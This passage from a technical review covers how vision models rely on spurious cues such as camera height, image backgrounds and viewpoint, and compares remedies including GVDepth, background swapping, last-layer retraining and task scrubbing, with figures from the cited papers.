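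The system also has to notice when it leaves this range. *GVDepth* (Koledić, Petrović and colleagues, 2024) measures a camera's height and tilt by finding the road in each image with a segmentation network and fitting a plane to the measured depths of road points within 20 m. These depths have to come from a source other than the depth network, such as a laser scanner or a second camera. The height check would always pass if it used the depth network's own depth map, because that network places each road point where a camera 1.65 m high would see it. The fitted plane would then lie 1.65 m below the camera, whatever the camera's true height.

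For cars the system recognises, an easier check is to compare the distance estimated from apparent size with the distance estimated from vertical position in the image. The two estimates will disagree if the camera's height changes or the road slopes, but not if someone fits a longer lens, which affects both equally.

### Building the camera's geometry into the network

Kumar and colleagues found that giving a detector the camera's geometry as an extra input hardly helped, and that averaging two kinds of estimate recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Koledić and colleagues make the geometry part of the calculation instead. Their network, GVDepth, estimates distance in four steps:

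1. For each pixel, it predicts y, the image row of the ground point directly below whatever the pixel shows. A car's rear window and the tyre below it therefore get nearly the same row.
2. A fixed formula converts the row to a distance, Z = fY/(y cos θ - f sin θ), where θ is the camera's upward tilt. This is the contact-point formula without the small-tilt approximation.
3. A second branch estimates distance as if every camera had the same focal length, then multiplies by the ratio of the real focal length to the standard one. This is the correction that apparent size needs.
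4. The network predicts an uncertainty for each estimate and weights each one by the uncertainty of the other.

If size gives 24 m with an uncertainty of 3, and position gives 20 m with an uncertainty of 1, the result is (1 × 24 + 3 × 20)/4 = 21 m.

Each version of GVDepth learns from one set of driving images. Koledić and colleagues randomly crop and resize these images to imitate other cameras, because otherwise the network could ignore the conversion. Cropping and resizing cannot imitate a different camera height, so height enters only through the formula.

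They trained networks on each of five collections and tested them on all five. The table gives the average relative error of the networks trained on KITTI. The ordinary network had the same cropping and resizing but no conversion:

| Test images | Camera height | Ordinary network | Size only | Position only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 1.66 m | 6.0% | 5.8% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| DrivingStereo | 1.74 m | 25.6% | 12.0% | 10.4% | 10.2% |
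| Waymo | 2.15 m | 31.6% | 19.1% | 13.4% | 14.3% |
| Argoverse | 1.68 m | 46.3% | 10.5% | 14.7% | 10.5% |
| DDAD | 1.46 m | 16.1% | 14.2% | 14.3% | 11.8% |

The conversions made almost no difference on KITTI itself, so a test on familiar images would not have shown their value. The ordinary network did worst on Argoverse, whose camera is only 2 cm higher than KITTI's. Correcting for focal length alone removed most of that error, so a monitor that checked only camera height would have missed the main problem.

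On Waymo, which has the highest camera, position did better than size. Koledić and colleagues suggest that the higher viewpoint changes how large objects look. Alternatively, the size-only network may also use vertical position, since nothing in its design prevents this. A network tied to KITTI's camera height would underestimate distances in Waymo images by about 23 percent.

Combining the cues can increase error. Networks trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI had an error of 8.3 percent with position alone and 10.9 percent with both cues. Still, the KITTI-trained version had an error of 11.8 percent on DDAD, close to the 10.6 percent of Metric3D, which was trained on 8 million images instead of 23,000.

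Of the methods described here, GVDepth comes closest to turning vertical position into a principled cue, because its output depends on the camera's height, tilt and focal length in the way geometry requires. It does not check that the ground is flat, although its uncertainty rose on a sloping road and for a car whose point of contact with the ground was hidden. It also depends on good calibration. Adding random errors to the camera's height and tilt increased the error of both the position-only and combined versions, though the increase was smaller for the combined version.

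### Estimating the geometry from a drone's image

A drone's height and tilt change constantly, so *DAPM* (Ling, Diao and colleagues, 2026) calculates an "ideal ground depth" for every pixel from the camera's height, pitch, roll and field of view. This depth is the distance to an imaginary flat ground. For a camera 50 m up and tilted 60 degrees from straight down, the value at the centre of the image is 50/cos 60° = 100 m.

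The drone's sensors could supply these four numbers, but Ling and colleagues consider those readings unreliable in bad conditions, so the network estimates the numbers from the image. It converts them into a ground map and combines the map with its other features to predict depth. Because the map is only an input, the network can predict depths that differ from the map where there are buildings or hills. Training also penalises differences between the estimated map and the one calculated from the true camera position.

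Ling and colleagues trained the network on 41,186 images from a driving simulator and tested it on 857 more, with heights from 10 to 100 m and a wide range of angles. Adding the ground map raised the share of pixels whose estimated depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth from 88.2 to 92.7 percent. The average relative error fell from 39 to 25 percent, which is still large.

The median errors were 2.4 degrees in pitch and 3.1 m in height. In the example above, that pitch error would change the ground distance at the centre from 100 to 108 m. If the camera pointed 80 degrees from straight down, the same error would change the distance from 288 to 376 m, so the map is least reliable near the horizon.

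The published formula for the map also miscalculates a ground point's sideways distance, because it treats the camera as if it pointed straight down. For a pixel 30 degrees to the side in the same example, the formula gives 104 m instead of the correct 115 m. The network can learn to compensate because it does not have to follow the map, but this also makes it hard to tell how much the network uses the geometry. Feeding it a map calculated for the wrong height would test this.

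### Crossing the cue and the answer in the data

If a cue has no dependable link to the answer, the most direct remedy is to train on images where the cue and the answer vary independently. In the Waterbirds training set, the background usually matches the bird, with 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the one of these four combinations that a classifier handles worst.

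Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, make the missing combinations automatically. They mark which patches contain the bird in 287 images and train a small network to do the same for the rest. They then cut out each bird, fill the hole in the background, and paste the birds onto random backgrounds. They compared this with other methods, both on the full training set and after removing the two rare groups:

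| Training method | Worst-group accuracy, full set | Rare groups removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Background swapping | Above 92.7% | 92.2% |

Swapping depends on good edits. Masks that included some background around the bird did little harm, but masks that cut off parts of the bird sharply reduced accuracy. An edit can also accidentally change the right answer. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) tested this on a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. When Alavi varied only the background, worst-group accuracy was 93.4 percent. Pasting the wrong kind of bird into 5 percent of the edited images, without changing the label, reduced it to 63.4 percent.

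For a depth network, the equivalent is to vary the camera's height and tilt so that the same image row corresponds to many different distances. The images have to stay geometrically correct, because the network should learn the role of the horizon rather than ignore vertical position.

### Reweighting groups and retraining the last layer

If the training set contains some counterexamples, training can give them more weight. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2 percent of the Waterbirds training set, so they have little effect on the average loss. Giving the four groups equal weight would make each of these images count about 21 times as much. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) keeps shifting weight to whichever group has the highest loss, but it needs a background label for every training image. Just Train Twice (JTT) doesn't need these labels. It trains one network,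 then trains another with extra weight on the images the first got wrong.

Last-layer retraining takes less computation than training a whole network because it refits only the final classifier, on a smaller set of images with equal numbers from each group. It can work because an ordinary network often recognises the bird but gives the background too much weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that ordinary networks reached a worst-group accuracy of almost 94 percent on test images with the backgrounds removed.

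Results on the full Waterbirds set vary between studies. Roder and Schweighofer report 90.7 percent for last-layer retraining and 82.2 percent for Group DRO, Alavi reports 92.2 and 86.3 percent, and *SAGE* (2026) reports 92.9 and 89.9 percent. Roder and Schweighofer decided when to stop training without using group labels, which may explain some of their lower figures. Last-layer retraining and Group DRO both fail when the rare groups are missing, because neither can give weight to a group with no images.

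Last-layer retraining also fails if the network never learned the intended feature. Alavi trained networks from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four added shortcuts. Retraining the last layer on edited images gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0 percent, compared with 71.3 percent for retraining the whole network. On the two-shortcut Waterbirds, where the networks started from ImageNet training, the figures were 95.7 and 98.2 percent. Investigators can check by removing the cue from some test images. If accuracy recovers, the network has probably learned the intended feature.

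Raising accuracy on the worst group can lower it on another. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) tested retraining on skin images, where a coloured patch was the shortcut. Accuracy on malignant cases without a patch rose from 64.4 to 85.8 percent, but accuracy on benign cases without a patch dropped significantly, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

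### Robots that follow the view instead of the instruction

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) studied models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They trained each model on two tasks filmed from different viewpoints, so the viewpoint alone revealed the task. They then gave each model the instruction for one task with images from the viewpoint of the other.

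Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the visual features. The total loss is

L = L_action + w × L_task

The classifier learns to lower L_task, but the sign of its gradient is reversed before it reaches the visual layers, so they learn to raise it. The visual signal for the task therefore keeps changing during training, and the instruction becomes the more dependable guide. The table gives the results in a simulator, where the shortcut rate is the share of crossed trials in which the robot attempted the task that matched the viewpoint:

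| Model | Success on crossed trials | Shortcut rate | Success on ordinary trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |

SmolVLA never took the shortcut, even though it had the same training data as the other models, so switching models can also be a remedy. But it still failed 90 percent of the crossed trials before scrubbing, so a low shortcut rate doesn't show that a model can do the task. For π0.5, scrubbing worked in two of three training runs, and in the third the shortcut rate stayed at about 90 percent.

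Scrubbing also improved a physical robot's performance. When cup colour and a background towel both revealed the task, scrubbing took one version of SmolVLA from failing every crossed trial to succeeding in all of them, though Gerigk and colleagues trained only one model for each condition. A linear probe could still identify the task from the visual features after scrubbing, so the models retained the cue but relied on it less.

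The method needs task labels and a different w for each model, ranging from 0.175 to 12 in these experiments. Gerigk and colleagues chose w partly by success on crossed trials, so a developer who has no such trials to tune on may get somewhat worse results.

### Guidance from a language model

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* tests a remedy that needs no labels for the cue. The explicit form trains the vision model to produce similar features for images of two classes when a language model produces similar embeddings for the classes' descriptions. The implicit form passes image features through a frozen part of a language model before they reach the classifier.

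On Waterbirds, explicit guidance raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 12.5 percent to 18.2 percent, and implicit guidance raised it to 20.2 percent, so these networks still mostly relied on the background. The gains were larger on photographs of faces in which hair colour predicted gender during training. Explicit guidance raised accuracy there from 61.3 to 72.1 percent, and implicit guidance raised it to 75.9 percent. Implicit guidance reduced accuracy on two of three ordinary image collections, by 1.4 and 2.9 percentage points.

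Control experiments suggest that language accounts for only part of the improvement on faces. Explicit guidance still reached 68.9 percent with the descriptions assigned to the wrong classes, and 67.3 percent with random weights in the language model. More than half of the gain therefore remained without meaningful descriptions. For implicit guidance, shuffling the language model's weights left about two thirds of the gain.

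### Whether removing one shortcut strengthens another

Alavi cites Li and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on another. They called this the Whac-a-Mole effect. Alavi attributes it to the removed shortcut having compensated for errors caused by the other. In a simplified linear model, the classifier adds up fixed amounts of evidence from the intended feature and each shortcut.

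Suppose the bird contributes 1.5, the background 2 and a watermark 1. In an image where only the background is misleading, the total is 1.5 - 2 + 1 = 0.5, and the answer is right. If training removes the watermark's influence, the total falls to -0.5 and the answer is wrong, although the background has no more influence than before. In an image where the background and watermark are both misleading, the same change raises the total from -1.5 to -0.5, but the answer is still wrong. Alavi proves that in this model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, but can lower accuracy for other groups.

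The same pattern appeared in photographs. On the two-shortcut Waterbirds, removing reliance on the watermark alone lowered accuracy from 91.9 to 86.2 percent on images where only the background was misleading, but it raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5 to 85.8 percent. When Alavi removed reliance on both shortcuts, worst-group accuracy reached 98.2 percent. The side effect can be much larger. In the pictures of cats and dogs, which had eight shortcuts, removing reliance on four lowered accuracy by 42 percentage points on images where only the other four were misleading.

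However, when Stojnić and colleagues trained a layer to hide JPEG settings, interference from resizing and camera type usually fell too. Perhaps the encoder detected all of these traces through the same fine pixel detail, whereas a background and a watermark are separate sources of evidence. This explanation, which nobody has tested directly, would mean that removing one shortcut weakens others that depend on the same features but exposes errors from unrelated ones.

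Removing shortcuts can also reduce ordinary accuracy, because they are useful when they agree with the answer. Alavi's networks with four shortcuts were 99.2 percent accurate on images like the training data, but the animals alone were enough for only about 73 percent accuracy.

### Checking that a remedy worked

To check a remedy, investigators should first repeat the test that exposed the cue, on images they did not use to choose the remedy. For a depth network, they would move the horizon again with tilted crops and check that estimated distances no longer change. If the remedy supplies the camera's geometry, they should also supply a false value. Giving GVDepth's position branch a height of 1.80 m for a camera that is 1.65 m high should raise every estimate by 9 percent.

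Tests of other cues should cover every combination, including images where only an untargeted cue is misleading. They should measure changes in the model's score as well as in its answers. When Alavi's networks relied on eight shortcuts, changing one rarely changed the answer because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while one that measured changes in the score found all eight.

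The comparison model should have the same extra data, training time and added layers, but not the ingredient that supposedly makes the remedy work. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a method that kept worst-group accuracy above 90 percent on a version of Waterbirds with no counterexamples and beat a control trained on the same additional data with the correct labels. Without such a control, Ali and colleagues might have credited an improvement to their diagnosis of boundary errors, when ordinary fine-tuning improved the model more.

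The test should also include ordinary images, since strengthening Qwen3-VL's depth signal helped when cues conflicted but hurt slightly when they agreed. Investigators should repeat the training several times and report each run, because an average can hide differences between runs. π0.5's shortcut rate averaged 28 percent across three runs, but none of the runs had a rate close to that.
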